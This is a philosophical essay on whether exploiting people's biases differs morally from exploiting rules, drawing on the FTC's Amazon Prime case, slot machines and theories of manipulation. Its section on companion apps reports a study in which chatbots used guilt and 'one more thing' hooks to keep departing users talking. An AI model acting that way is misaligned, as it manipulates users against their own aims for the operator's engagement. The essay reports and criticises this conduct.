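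Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, while cancelling took four pages and six clicks, with fifteen options along the way, as Courthouse News reported from the FTC's complaint. After customers asked to cancel, Amazon offered them discounts and suggested that they turn off automatic renewal instead. Amazon called this process Iliad, after Homer's epic about the Trojan War. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that executives slowed or rejected simpler designs because they hurt the company's earnings.

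According to internal documents described in Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*, cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the Iliad cancellation process. There was no comparison group of customers who kept the old process, so something else may have caused part of the fall. If Iliad did cause it, it worked differently from silent renewal, because a member who opens the cancellation page has already remembered that she is paying and decided to stop. Iliad could only make her change her mind or give up.

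The staff knew that people were joining by mistake. Employees described unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer" and the business of driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world". According to a draft memo cited by the FTC, Amazon decided against making enrolment clearer because its results would suffer a "shock" (Subscription Insider, 2023). The FTC picked these remarks from a large company's files, and the first two sound like employees objecting. But if the FTC described the memo fairly, it is hard to explain innocently, because a clearer page could shock the business only if many people were joining who would not have joined had they understood the offer better.

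Amazon argued that its designs met or exceeded industry standards and were clear to most customers (Fortune, 2025). That may well be true, but if 95% of 100 million shoppers understand a page, five million are still confused, and the company collects money from them.

On 17 September 2025 the court ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the terms, according to the settlement order reproduced by OpenClassActions. The court left a jury to decide whether cancelling was simple enough, but the two sides settled on the fourth day of the trial, as Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) recounts.

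Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people. The refunds average about $43 for each of them, or roughly three months of Prime at $15 a month. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime, state the price and renewal terms during enrolment, and let people cancel easily by the same method they had used to join. An independent supervisor oversees the refunds. Two executives the FTC had also sued paid nothing but must comply with the order for three years.

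Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2025), so the settlement does not establish that it did everything the FTC alleged. The company told reporters that it had already made the required changes, some of them years earlier (Axios, *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*, 2025). The firmest finding against Amazon is the ruling on billing details, which concerns what it told customers and when.

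### Companion apps

Some newer products rely on their users' good manners. Companion apps let people talk to a chatbot that plays a friend or partner, and users often say goodbye before they leave. It is usually polite to answer someone who speaks to you as you are leaving, and a chatbot's reply can trigger the same habit, even though leaving would hurt nobody's feelings.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular companion apps. They had a language model pose as a user 200 times on each app, chatting briefly and then saying it was leaving. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies contained what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and some hinted at a secret. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish,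 which a public benefit corporation runs for users' wellbeing, produced none.

The contrast with Flourish suggests that companies can prevent such replies if they want to. The other five may not have planned them, though, since a chatbot that imitates human conversation might produce clingy replies without being designed to. Either way, the companies benefit from longer conversations, because they earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and, in some cases, advertising.

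To see whether the replies worked, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, send a farewell, and then leave or keep chatting. After a polite goodbye from the chatbot, people sent 0.23 more messages on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they sent 3.60 and stayed for about 98 seconds instead of 16. Replies that tried to make them feel guilty or pretended to grab their arm also kept people talking, but for less time.

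Enjoyment did not explain the effect. In a second experiment, people who got the "one more thing" message were more curious than people who got a plain goodbye, but the two groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations from the first experiment in which people replied to a manipulative farewell. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and more than two-fifths were polite about it.

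However, the researchers told participants to say goodbye after the 15 minutes, so some may have been happy to continue. A minute and a half is also a small loss that would matter mainly to someone who experienced it every night.

A final experiment asked 1,137 people to read one of these exchanges and judge the company. A chatbot that begged the user not to leave made participants much more inclined to quit the app and warn others. The "one more thing" message did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues point out that this makes the message attractive to companies, because the tactic that kept people longest also damaged goodwill least. Even if competition discourages cruder tricks, customers who don't resent this one have little reason to switch to a competitor.

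### What customers would have chosen

All these studies compare what people do under one design with what they do under another. Calling the difference a loss to customers requires judging which design let them act on their real preferences, and that judgment can't rest on the numbers alone. It is fairly easy in StubHub's case. People who saw the full price early knew more when they picked their seats, so their choices are a better guide to what customers wanted. But those who saw the fees late still saw them before paying, and some may have been glad of the better seat at the event.

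Lapses after a card is replaced don't reliably show that subscribers no longer wanted the service. A subscriber who lets a service lapse may have stopped wanting it, or she may still want it but keep putting off entering her new card number, in which case inertia has deprived her of something she values. About a fifth of the accounts that Einav and colleagues saw lapse for at least two months resumed during the study period, and some of those subscribers probably never meant to leave.

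Much of the sellers' income comes from people who would rather not be customers. Avner Strulov-Shlain, one of the economists behind the newspaper experiment, called this bad, "but unclear just how bad", in *Discussion*, a commentary on their work. In the video service example, the 200 forgetful members pay $8,000 in total however much they watch, so the service's accounts don't show how much they lose. If each member gets $9 worth of viewing from a month that costs $10, they lose $1 a month each, or $800 in total. If they never watch anything, they lose the full $8,000.

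Usage records show that the newspaper's automatically renewed subscribers hardly visited its website, which suggests that most of them were paying for almost nothing. A few may have liked having the paper available in case they wanted it, as people do with a gym membership, and only they could say whether that was worth the price.

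## Whether a mind is a different kind of target from a rule

Schneier thinks that anyone who can hack minds can hack every system that people run, according to *The Hacking of Organizational Systems*, a review of *A Hacker's Mind*. If a mind is just another system, the video service did to its members roughly what Ana did to its terms, and people who resent only the service need to explain the difference.

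### Four possible differences

Silent renewal takes money from people, whereas Ana takes it from a company. This is the most obvious difference between them, but it doesn't hold in every case, because exploiting rules can cost people money too. Goldman Sachs faced accusations of manipulating the price of aluminium, which depended partly on how much was available. According to the same review, the bank had the metal trucked between warehouses every day for years, which made it harder to get and cost consumers an estimated $5 billion. A settlement ended the case in 2022. If the accusation was right, the bank exploited the way the price was set, and everyone who bought a canned drink paid slightly more as a result.

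Biases can also cost institutions money. Suppose a salesman asks $90,000 for a hospital scanner worth $50,000, knowing that the first number people hear pulls their later estimates towards it. The purchasing manager negotiates the price down to $65,000 and is pleased with the deal. The $15,000 loss is the hospital's rather than hers, but she may well resent the salesman when she finds out. Her resentment suggests that a person can have a complaint because someone used her judgement against her aims, even if somebody else pays.

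Another suggestion is that people can repair rules but not minds. In 1729 Voltaire and some friends noticed that a French lottery was paying out more than all its tickets cost, so they bought the tickets. The organisers could stop this by changing the prizes, but nobody can redesign human memory. Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, adds that some weaknesses are worth keeping. Dealing with others in good faith makes a person easier to exploit, but it would be bad to discourage good faith. Someone who read every contract with suspicion would seldom lose $10 to a video service, but living with that much suspicion would be unpleasant.

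Some rules, such as the one on disabled parking, are hard to repair too. And people can protect themselves from some of their biases, as many newspaper readers did by refusing a trial that renewed automatically. The difference is mostly in how much effort the protection takes. Parliament stopped bed and breakfasting for every investor with one 30-day rule, while a forgetful person has to guard against forgetting each time she subscribes to something. This makes bias exploitation more persistent and often more harmful, but it doesn't explain why it was wrong. If someone invented a pill next year that cured forgetfulness, the member who lost $110 this year would have just as much to complain about.

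Some rule-makers expect people to test their rules, and perhaps that matters. Tax authorities employ staff to look for loopholes, and the food company that sold David Phillips his pudding had lawyers. But the organisers of a school fair who give a free lunch to anyone who brings a dish to share have not planned for a man who brings a bowl of ice. Customers also often expect sellers to try tricks on them, as the newspaper's warier readers did. Expecting something is also different from allowing it. A shopkeeper who loses stock to thieves every week expects more thefts, but that does not excuse the thieves.

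The remaining possible difference is that people whose biases are exploited don't know that anyone is trying to exploit them. This fits the member whose free month ends without notice and the croupier who turned the cards for Phillip Ivey. It doesn't fit StubHub's experienced customers, who had already paid the fees it showed late in a purchase. It also doesn't separate minds from rules, since a tax office may take years to notice a shelter, an arrangement whose main purpose is to reduce tax.

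Ignorance doesn't always give people grounds for complaint, either. A poker player doesn't know which of his opponent's bets are bluffs, and people at a magic show don't know where the coin went, but they all chose to come knowing that somebody might try to fool them. That informed choice seems to matter more than any of the four differences.

### Agreeing to a contest

The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2005) argues along these lines in *Is it morally wrong to profit from other people's mistakes or stupidity?*, a short answer to a member of the public. He distinguishes between passively profiting from a mistake and taking advantage of it. If your neighbour wrongly believes that the law forbids him to build a tower block, you may go on enjoying your view. But Pogge thinks it is generally wrong to take advantage of a mistake, especially if you caused it, for example by provoking someone into a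 bet she cannot win.

Pogge makes an exception for competitive games such as chess, poker and boxing, where you may trick your opponent into a mistake and then exploit it. He sets three conditions. You must stay within the rules, so you may not offer your chess opponent a sleeping pill in the hope that he takes it for a mint. Your opponent must have joined voluntarily, and you must not have lured him in by exploiting his stupidity, for example by pretending to be a very poor poker player. The rules must also be morally acceptable, which excludes duels and games that give one side an unfair advantage from the start.

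If agreement to a contest is what matters morally, our judgments of four familiar cases should depend more on whether there was such an agreement than on whether the target was a rule or a mind.

| | The parties agreed to a contest | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Using a rule** | Card counting at blackjack | A tax shelter |
| **Using a mind** | Bluffing at poker | Silent renewal |

Most people's reactions probably follow the columns, in that they rather admire the card counter and the bluffer but object to the tax shelter and the silent renewal. Using another person's mind for gain cannot be wrong in itself, because a bluffer works directly on an opponent's beliefs and fears, sometimes for a great deal of money, and the loser has no grounds for complaint.

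The columns don't explain everything, though. Phillips belongs in the same box as the tax shelter because he and the food company had not agreed to a contest, yet he did little or nothing wrong and so needed no excuse. The lack of a contest therefore removes one excuse for an act but doesn't make the act wrong.

It is harder to find someone like Phillips for the box below. A café owner might bake with the door open because the smell makes passers-by forget their diets. Customers who enjoy the bread and don't regret it have no complaint, but then she probably didn't lead them away from what they wanted. She led those who do regret it to act against their own aims, which is what exploiting a bias means. Phillips defeated the purpose of a promotion, but defeating other people's purposes is often innocent, as when someone opens a better café next door. Getting people to defeat their own purposes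 needs more justification, even if they lose only the price of a loaf.

So there is some moral difference between exploiting a mind and exploiting a rule, but only where the parties have not agreed to a contest. Even then, exploiting a bias isn't always worse than exploiting a rule. Few people would think the café owner acts worse than a multinational that shelters a billion dollars from tax.

### Exploiting a person

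In 1988, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote that whenever one person exploits another, the exploiter gains "by turning some characteristic of B to his own advantage", where B is the person exploited (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Feinberg thought this could be morally unsavoury even if B fully consented and came to no harm.

Feinberg's account clearly separates the video service, which profits from its members' forgetfulness, from Ana, who uses a clause that has nothing to do with anyone's character. But the account also covers many innocent acts. The bluffer, for example, profits from his opponent's nerves. Feinberg's own example is a driver who gets through thick fog by following another car's tail lights, which he called harmless parasitism because it does the other driver no harm. His account identifies a real difference between using people and using rules,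 but we can't tell from it when using people is wrong.

Whether it is wrong to exploit a person's characteristic may depend partly on the characteristic. Feinberg discussed the film *The Sting*, in which swindlers cheat a gangster called Lonnegan by playing on his greed, arrogance and vengefulness. Wood took him to be suggesting that this was morally acceptable, all things considered, and disagreed. In Wood's view, the audience's enjoyment at seeing a vicious man get what he deserves more than offsets the evil of exploiting him but doesn't remove it. Inertia and forgetfulness are not vices of this kind, so a business that profits from them can't even claim that its customers deserve it.

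Hill (1994) argues that an offer is exploitative only if it creates or takes advantage of a recognised psychological vulnerability that disturbs the person's ability to reason effectively. A false countdown clock could meet this condition by making a customer panic. Silent renewal fits less well, because the forgetful member can still reason effectively but isn't thinking about her subscription.

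In a 1987 essay on when using people becomes wrong, the political theorist Robert Goodin distinguishes exploiting a situation from exploiting a person. *The Paradox of Exploitation* (Ferguson 2013) sets out his argument. Someone who hands out advertising leaflets at a concert gate exploits the concert, because people came for the music, and that need not be wrong. Exploiting a person is always pro tanto wrong, but not every use of a person's traits counts as exploiting the person. Vrousalis gives the example of a footballer who exploits an opponent's weak dribbling, which need not mean exploiting the opponent. Goodin thought that using a trait becomes exploiting the whole person when the use is unfair, as when a thief takes advantage of someone's honesty or blindness.

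He then rejected several explanations of the unfairness. It can't be coercion, because that would make exploitation the same as theft. It can't be a lack of reciprocity, because gifts lack it too. It can't be manipulation, because manipulation is usually hidden and some exploitation happens in the open. Using another person isn't enough either, since a butcher and a baker use each other whenever they trade. You might also use a large stranger at an outdoor event to keep the sun out of your eyes, without his consent and without treating him unfairly.

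Goodin concluded that exploitation consists in "playing for advantage" where that is inappropriate. He thought one should not do it against four kinds of people:

- those who have given up playing for advantage themselves;
- those who are no match for you;
- those who are unfit or unable to play at all;
- those whose grave misfortune is what gives you your advantage.

Several of these fit the customers of the video service. A woman who signs up to watch a film after work is not trying to outwit anybody, and she is no match for a company that can test two renewal pages on 100,000 people and keep the one that earns more. A man with dementia who accepts every renewal notice he gets in the post is unable to play. The last group would include people who need bottled water after an earthquake, and their weakness has nothing to do with how they think.

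Goodin's list doesn't match the division between minds and rules. A charity has given up playing for advantage, so someone who takes everything its carelessly worded offer allows may be doing what Goodin objects to without exploiting anyone's biases. A bluffer does target other players' minds, but Goodin's objection doesn't apply if the players are equals.

Some entries on Goodin's list are too broad as they stand. Ferguson reports Michael Otsuka's doubt about the first, which would forbid anyone to compete with a robber baron who renounces his cut-throat tactics but keeps his fortune. The second would forbid a grandmaster to beat a beginner who had paid to enter an open tournament. The natural reply is that the beginner chose to play, which suggests that the list needs the idea of a contest.

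### When the duty to hold back is open to abuse

The list is based on a duty to protect the vulnerable, which Goodin says applies whatever made them vulnerable. Ferguson objects that people can exploit this duty. For example, a man driving home in a rainstorm can take a long, safe road or a short, muddy one on which he has a 50% chance of getting stuck. He knows that a farmer lives beside the muddy road and that, if Goodin is right, she would have to rescue him without making a profit. So he takes the muddy road and gets stuck.

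If the farmer charges the driver more than the rescue costs her, she profits from his vulnerability. If she doesn't, he profits from her vulnerability, because he uses her sense of duty to get a cheap rescue. Ferguson thinks Goodin must either say that each of them must avoid exploiting the other, which they cannot both do, or deny that the driver exploits the farmer, which leaves out a clear case of exploitation.

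Ferguson makes a similar objection to Ruth Sample, who holds that one way to exploit people is to profit from dealing with them while neglecting their basic needs. His example has two people, here called Al and Bea. Bea has $50. Al can either take $50 too or toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Afterwards they can do a job together that brings in $11. If one of them is richer, that person hires the other for $5 and keeps $6; otherwise they split the money.

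If no one has a duty to the poor, the coin toss and the safe choice are each worth $55.50 to Al. The toss leaves him with $106 if he wins and $5 if he loses, and the safe choice gives him $50 plus half of the $11. But if anyone who hires a person must leave that person with at least $10, Bea has to pay Al $10 instead of $5 when he loses the toss. His average from the toss rises to $58, and hers falls from $55.50 to $53. By gambling, Al gains an average of $2.50 from Bea because she follows her conscience.

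Ferguson's later article, *Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015), describes such duties as creating moral hazards, which are temptations to take risks because someone else will bear the loss. The same could happen with subscriptions. If the video service had to refund every member who forgot to cancel, however careless, some members would stop checking their bank statements, and careful members would pay higher prices as a result. A few people would also falsely claim to have forgotten.

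This is a good reason not to make sellers insure customers against every mistake, but a much weaker reason to let them arrange for the mistakes to happen. The farmer played no part in getting the driver stuck in the mud, whereas the service chose a design that charges people if they do nothing. It could send a reminder instead, and it's hard to see how anyone could abuse that.

*A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* places the deepest wrong in taking excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse, and so avoids a general duty to protect the vulnerable. This works well for the example of the earthquake and the water. It works less well for silent renewal, because $10 is not an excessive price for a month of films and any member could refuse to pay it whenever she thought of it. A defender could reply that she can't reasonably refuse a charge she has forgotten, but then "cannot refuse"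 would mean something close to "does not notice".

### Carr's comparison with poker

If agreeing to a contest excuses so much, businesses have an interest in calling business a contest. Albert Carr argued that it is one in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1968). He claimed that most executives sometimes have to mislead people by misstating, concealing or exaggerating things, and that one who refuses is at a heavy disadvantage. He argued that nobody thinks worse of poker because it rewards cunning, and he wrote that business, too, has "the impersonal character of a game" (quoted in Lee, *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*). He concluded that business has its own ethics and should not be judged by private morality.

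Carr took the rules of this game to be the law. Kirkpatrick (2002), in *A Critique of “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, points out that this would excuse a great deal, since laws can themselves be immoral. On Carr's view, silent renewal would be good play in any country that had not banned it.

Carr's comparison is most plausible where both sides are bargaining. Two executives haggling over a warehouse both know that a "final offer" may not be final. The Theology of Work Project suggests that bluffing seems acceptable because people assume that everyone knows the rules of the game. But a woman who joins a video service is not bargaining with its managers, and she may not know that they think of themselves as playing a game. Pogge does count competition among firms as a game in which one may exploit mistakes, but the customers are more like what the firms are competing for than like other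 players.

People can't easily leave, either. The teaching notes *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"* list this among several objections, along with the fact that people's livelihoods are at stake. Someone who dislikes poker can stay at home, but everyone has to buy food and find somewhere to live. The objection is weaker against a video service, which is a luxury, than against a landlord or an electricity company.

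Even if business were a game, it would not follow that bluffing belongs in it. *Of Dice and Men* objects that Carr treats poker and games in general as interchangeable, though only some games involve bluffing. Ten-pin bowling, for example, offers very little scope for it.

Kirkpatrick goes further and denies that business is a game at all. He quotes the economist Ludwig von Mises, who wrote that a card player wins by outsmarting his opponent, while a businessman makes money by supplying customers with things they want. This description doesn't fit subscription services that earn much of their revenue from customers' inattention. Mises is more convincing about what would justify profits. If businesses deserve their money for giving customers what they want, they need another justification for the money they make from customers who want to leave. The philosopher Joseph Heath does think that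 competition changes what firms may do, but he also holds that they should not profit from market failures.

In *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, Alan Strudler says that other writers have largely rejected Carr's ideas, and he defends some bluffing on a different ground. He argues that people who negotiate take on the risk of being lied to about the other side's reservation price, the worst price at which it would still make a deal. He thinks this can make such lies acceptable if the context is fair enough, though he doesn't claim that people consent to them.

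This is a better defense than Carr's of a business that discloses its automatic subscription renewals. A reader who takes the newspaper's trial has accepted the risk of forgetting to cancel only if she has some idea how forgetful she is. It is also doubtful that the context is fair when the business has measured how often people forget and the reader has only a vague sense of it.

### Slot machines

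People who play slot machines seem to have agreed to how the machines affect them. They choose to play, they generally know that the casino makes money in the long run, and the machine follows rules that a regulator has approved. If agreement is all that matters morally, they have no grounds for complaint.

On an old slot machine with a single line of symbols, a player who bets $1 usually either loses it or gets back at least as much as she bet. Modern machines let her bet on many lines at once. If she bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines and one line pays 30 cents, she has lost 70 cents of her $1 bet. The machine still flashes, plays a winning tune and displays the 30 cents as a win. Psychologists call this a loss disguised as a win.

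In *Losses Disguised as Wins in Modern Multi-Line Video Slot Machines*, Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010) had 40 novices play one of these games while sensors measured how much they sweated, a sign of excitement. The players sweated about as much after disguised losses as after real wins, and more than after ordinary losses. This doesn't show that they believed they had won, because lights and music can be exciting even to someone who knows the spin lost money.

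Better evidence comes from what players remember. In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (2014), Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues had 96 gamblers use a simulated machine with and without winning sounds. Players overestimated how often they had won by about 15% without the sounds and 24% with them. In a further experiment, the group added a losing sound after disguised losses, and players became better at recognising them as losses. So part of the confusion comes from a design choice that a manufacturer could easily reverse.

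A casino could answer that it hides nothing, since the machine always displays the player's remaining credit. Most of the gamblers in the sound experiment also preferred playing with the sounds on, so the sounds may be part of what they are paying for.

Still, agreeing to a contest does not usually mean agreeing to be misled about the score. A poker player may deceive you about his cards but not about how many chips you have left, because you need to know that to decide whether to keep playing. Disguised losses interfere with the same decision. A casino that believed its customers wanted the music could offer them the choice of a machine that celebrated only when they won more than they had bet. Anyone who still picked the noisier machine would have agreed to the music more fully than today's players have.

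It is also hard to call this a contest. A card counter can beat the casino by playing well, but a slot machine player can only press the button again or stop. Stopping is her only good move, and some people find it very hard.

An American gambler named Williams checked himself into a mental health facility, and Aztar, the casino where he had been gambling, barred him until he could show in writing that gambling would not harm him. He stayed away for about a year. When he relapsed in February 1999, the casino let him play without asking for the evidence and started sending him promotional mailings. He lost another $20,000 before it barred him again in August 2000. Whatever Williams had agreed to on his first visit, Aztar had reason to know that he had since tried to stop, and it had once treated him as unfit to play.

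## What makes playing on a person's weakness wrong

Most people asked what Aztar did wrong would probably mention the $20,000 that Williams lost after the casino let him back in. The simplest explanation of why it is wrong to play on people's weaknesses is that it harms them. Manipulators usually gain at the target's expense, and in close relationships manipulation can lead to abuse.

The video service's silent renewal often does harm too, but an explanation based on harm also counts against Ana. If she would otherwise have paid for her membership, her repeated free months cost the company as much as a year of forgetting to cancel costs a member. If she would otherwise have gone without, the company loses only the small cost of streaming films to her. Harm alone can't explain why people resent the service but smile at Ana, unless they think a company can better afford the loss.

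The harm explanation also leaves out some of the people whose forgetfulness the service exploits. Suppose Nadia forgets to cancel, and in the second month she finds a documentary series she loves and would gladly have paid $10 to see. She is better off because the service charged her, yet its managers treated her exactly as they treated the members who watched nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any people defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the target. People still argue about whether nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented, are manipulative even when they agree that the nudges help. Harm surely makes manipulation worse, but if that is all a defender of the harm explanation claims, something else must already make manipulation wrong.

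### Hidden influence and autonomy

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) trace the wrong to how the influence works. They define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide by exploiting weaknesses in how she thinks or feels.

This need not involve a false belief. One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Uber, whose app might tell drivers at the end of a shift that they were only $10 away from making $330. The figure could be accurate, but the message still exploits people's preoccupation with goals, even a goal someone else just picked for them.

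Susser and colleagues think such influence is wrong because it damages autonomy, which is people's capacity to make decisions they can recognise and endorse as their own. A driver who stays out until two in the morning to reach a round number may find it hard to explain why.

On their view, an influence is hidden if the target isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it. Silent renewal fits this description for a member who never realised that the free month would turn into a paid one. It fits less well for a member who read the terms and then forgot them. In the newspaper experiment, most readers who were prone to inertia knew it, so hidden influence would explain a wrong to only a minority of them. Ana hides nothing, since the company could find her name in its records in seconds.

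In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) objects that much manipulation is not hidden. He imagines an expert in online marketing who is about to turn thirty and keeps seeing advertisements for baby products. She had no plans to have children, and she knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits from it, but she still begins to have doubts.

Klenk's second argument doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to an example. Suppose a car dealer appeals to a buyer's pride and she sees through it. If manipulation has to stay hidden, the dealer did not manipulate her, so whether he manipulated her depends on how alert she was. Klenk worries that governments would then prefer to train the public to spot tricks rather than act against the people who use them. Susser and colleagues could answer that the dealer is still to blame for trying, just as a burglar is to blame when he finds the door locked.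 That answer covers the dealer but not the marketing expert, who was influenced even though she saw what was happening all along.

The philosopher Sarah Buss made a deeper objection in 2005, arguing that the duty not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with autonomy. A manipulator usually counts on his target to make a choice, so he hasn't taken her choice away. Buss also denied that autonomous people would reject all manipulation if they thought about it. Her best-known example is courtship, which often involves some manipulation and may even require it.

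Defenders of autonomy can reply to both points. They can say that autonomy includes being able to achieve one's chosen ends, which false information and pressure make harder. They can also say that any manipulation lovers would happily agree to is not wrongful.

Buss's first point is weaker for silent renewal than for most sales tricks. A flattered car buyer still chooses the car, but the forgetful member chooses nothing in the second month, which is why the service gets her $10.

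### Turning people's reasoning against them

Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia). A car dealer who thinks this way tells young parents that a car is safe and their single friends that it is fast, and hardly cares whether either claim is true.

Mills's remark suggests an older idea, associated with Immanuel Kant, that it is wrong to treat a person as a mere thing. But Kant had a very intellectual view of how people should deal with each other. Taken strictly, that view might forbid any appeal to the emotions, including a charity's photograph of a hungry child.

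Renzo's version of the idea, in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (2021), avoids some of this trouble. He points out that you can stop someone from acting on good reasons by drugging her or hitting her on the head, but neither is manipulation. A manipulator needs the target's mind to keep working. In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy painting a fence, and his friends decide for themselves that they want to do it. The more carefully they consider the evidence he has planted, the further they get from a sensible decision. In later work, Renzo describes this as turning a person's agency against itself to serve somebody else's ends.

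Renzo also answers Buss. In his main example, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. Bianca tries to kill Clint to save the people nearby. Renzo compares this with a version in which an optical illusion misleads her. He grants that she acts just as autonomously in both versions. But Al has wronged her, so he owes it to her to bear the harm that results from her mistake. If Clint can save himself only by killing Al or Bianca, he should kill Al.

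The same principle applies to ordinary sales. If a salesman manipulates a customer into buying a needlessly expensive insurance policy, Renzo says, he must compensate her for the extra cost. The compensation is limited because the manipulated person is still responsible for what she would have done if things had been as they seemed. Suppose a hotel site uses a false countdown to hurry a guest into booking an overpriced room. The site owes her the difference between that price and what she would have paid elsewhere, but not the cost of an expensive dinner she ordered.

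This explains a difference that the harm explanation leaves out. If one customer loses $50 because she misread a price, and another loses $50 because a salesman meant her to misread it, only the second is owed compensation by someone else.

Any view of this type has difficulty saying which reasons the manipulator interferes with. A greengrocer may believe that his customers have good reasons to eat less sugar, whatever they want for lunch. If those reasons count, he could frighten people away from the bakery next door without manipulating them, as long as he was right about sugar. In buying and selling, the customer's own aims and evidence seem a better measure of which reasons count, since she came to buy something and didn't ask the seller to improve her.

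Silent renewal is a harder case for Renzo than the false countdown. The countdown misdirects a customer's reasoning, but a member who has forgotten her subscription isn't reasoning about it at all. Renzo would probably have to find the wrong in what happened the day she joined. She reasoned that the free month would cost her nothing because she would cancel in time, and the managers designed the offer that way because they knew that many people who reason like this are mistaken. Her complaint seems fair, but a reader who took the newspaper's trial knowing how forgetful she was could not make it.

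Ana does not use anyone's reasoning against them, because software gives a free month to anyone who fills in the form. She would lose this defence if a clerk had to approve each application and she told him she was new, because she would then be doing to the clerk roughly what Phillip Ivey and his partner did to the croupier.

### Mistakes and carelessness

The philosopher Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, noticed that most clear examples of it involve either trickery, such as gaslighting, or pressure, such as nagging. His Mistake Account, set out in a 2025 book, is that both work by getting the target to make a mistake. Trickery leaves her with a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, while pressure leads her to act against her own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. For example, a man decides that lending his brother money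 would be foolish, still thinks so at the tenth request, and hands over the money.

In a 1996 paper, Noggle counted it as a fault to pay too much attention to something that matters less to the choice. A good deal of commercial practice involves this fault. For example, a ticket buyer might compare seats by their advertised prices even though she will also have to pay the fees.

In 2026 the Journal of Practical Ethics ran a debate between Noggle and Shlomo Cohen, who had also published a book on manipulation in 2025. Each wrote an article and a commentary on the other's theory. Cohen questions whether what is bad about making a mistake can explain what is bad about manipulation. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill wrongly may feel silly, but someone who learns that a friend has been manipulating her for months is more likely to feel violated.

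Noggle acknowledges a worry of this kind in the encyclopedia. One could reply that she feels violated because somebody meant her to make a mistake, much as a punch is worse than a fall that leaves the same bruise. This reply is plausible, but if it is right, the mistake is only part of what she minds.

Cohen also doubts that pressure always works through akrasia, and some cases support him. A father whose daughter has asked ninety times for a new $300 phone may correctly conclude that peace at dinner is worth the money. She has manipulated him, but it's hard to say what mistake he has made.

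It is not obvious that the video service induces a mistake. Members forget things without any help, and the managers have only arranged to be paid when they do. Ana could say something similar, because the people who drafted the company's terms left the gap before she arrived. If only causing a mistake matters, both Ana and the managers may have done nothing wrong.

The managers and Ana still differ, because the managers could send a reminder, whereas Ana had no control over how carefully the company wrote its terms. It is debatable whether withholding a cheap reminder amounts to inducing a lapse. Hiding the renewal date in small print would be a clearer case.

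Klenk defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude, not by what happens to the target. On his definition, you manipulate someone if you try to get her to do, think or feel something without caring whether your method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. This can be manipulation even when she has such reasons. A car dealer can sincerely believe that a car suits his customer and still manipulate her by flattering her into buying it, if he would have flattered her whether or not it told her anything about the car.

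This definition fits the way many companies design their websites. Managers can test different renewal pages and keep the one that earns the most without knowing why it does. If they never ask whether the page helped anyone decide, they are careless in Klenk's sense. Silent renewal is manipulative for the same reason, since it gives members no reason to stay and the managers don't mind that it doesn't.

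The definition also covers many people whom nobody would blame. A man who wears a suit to an interview may not care whether the suit reveals any reason to hire him. Klenk accepts that parents who use whatever works on small children are manipulating them. He replies that calling an act manipulative does not settle whether it is wrong, and he suspects that careless influence is often permissible. The reply is consistent, but Klenk then gives us grounds for calling silent renewal manipulative without explaining why we should object to it.

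Ana might even count as a manipulator herself, because she wants the company to give her another free month and doesn't care whether her application reveals a good reason to do so. But the managers decided in advance that a completed form was reason enough, and she completes it.

### Respect and welfare

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks we can accept more than one explanation of what makes manipulation wrong. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he suggests that manipulation is influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. His *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two objections to it. The first is that manipulation disrespects people by depriving them of agency and insulting their dignity. The second is that people are likely to fare worse when a manipulator's choice replaces theirs, because they usually know more about their own lives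 than outsiders do.

The argument from welfare is a good one against an official who tells strangers how to spend their evenings, but it is weaker against a company that keeps records. The video service can see that a member has watched nothing since March, while she has forgotten that she is paying. Here the outsider knows more than she does, and the managers use that information to estimate revenue when they could have used it to write to her. The objection from welfare is then only that she is harmed, which doesn't apply to Nadia, who was glad of her documentaries.

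The argument from respect does apply to Nadia. The managers could have asked her whether she wanted to start paying, but chose not to because too many members would have said no. They treated her answer as an obstacle, which was disrespectful whatever she would have said.

A critic could point out that Ana doesn't ask either. She never writes to the company to ask whether it minds her joining for the twelfth time, presumably because she can guess the reply. But the company has already answered in the terms it wrote. The member also agreed to terms, but she didn't write them, and the service makes money because she has stopped thinking about them. The difference is real but smaller than the contrast between a lone customer and a large company suggests. It would be smaller still if the terms Ana uses had been written by a volunteer at a village film club who had never imagined anyone like her.

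### Two dissenting views

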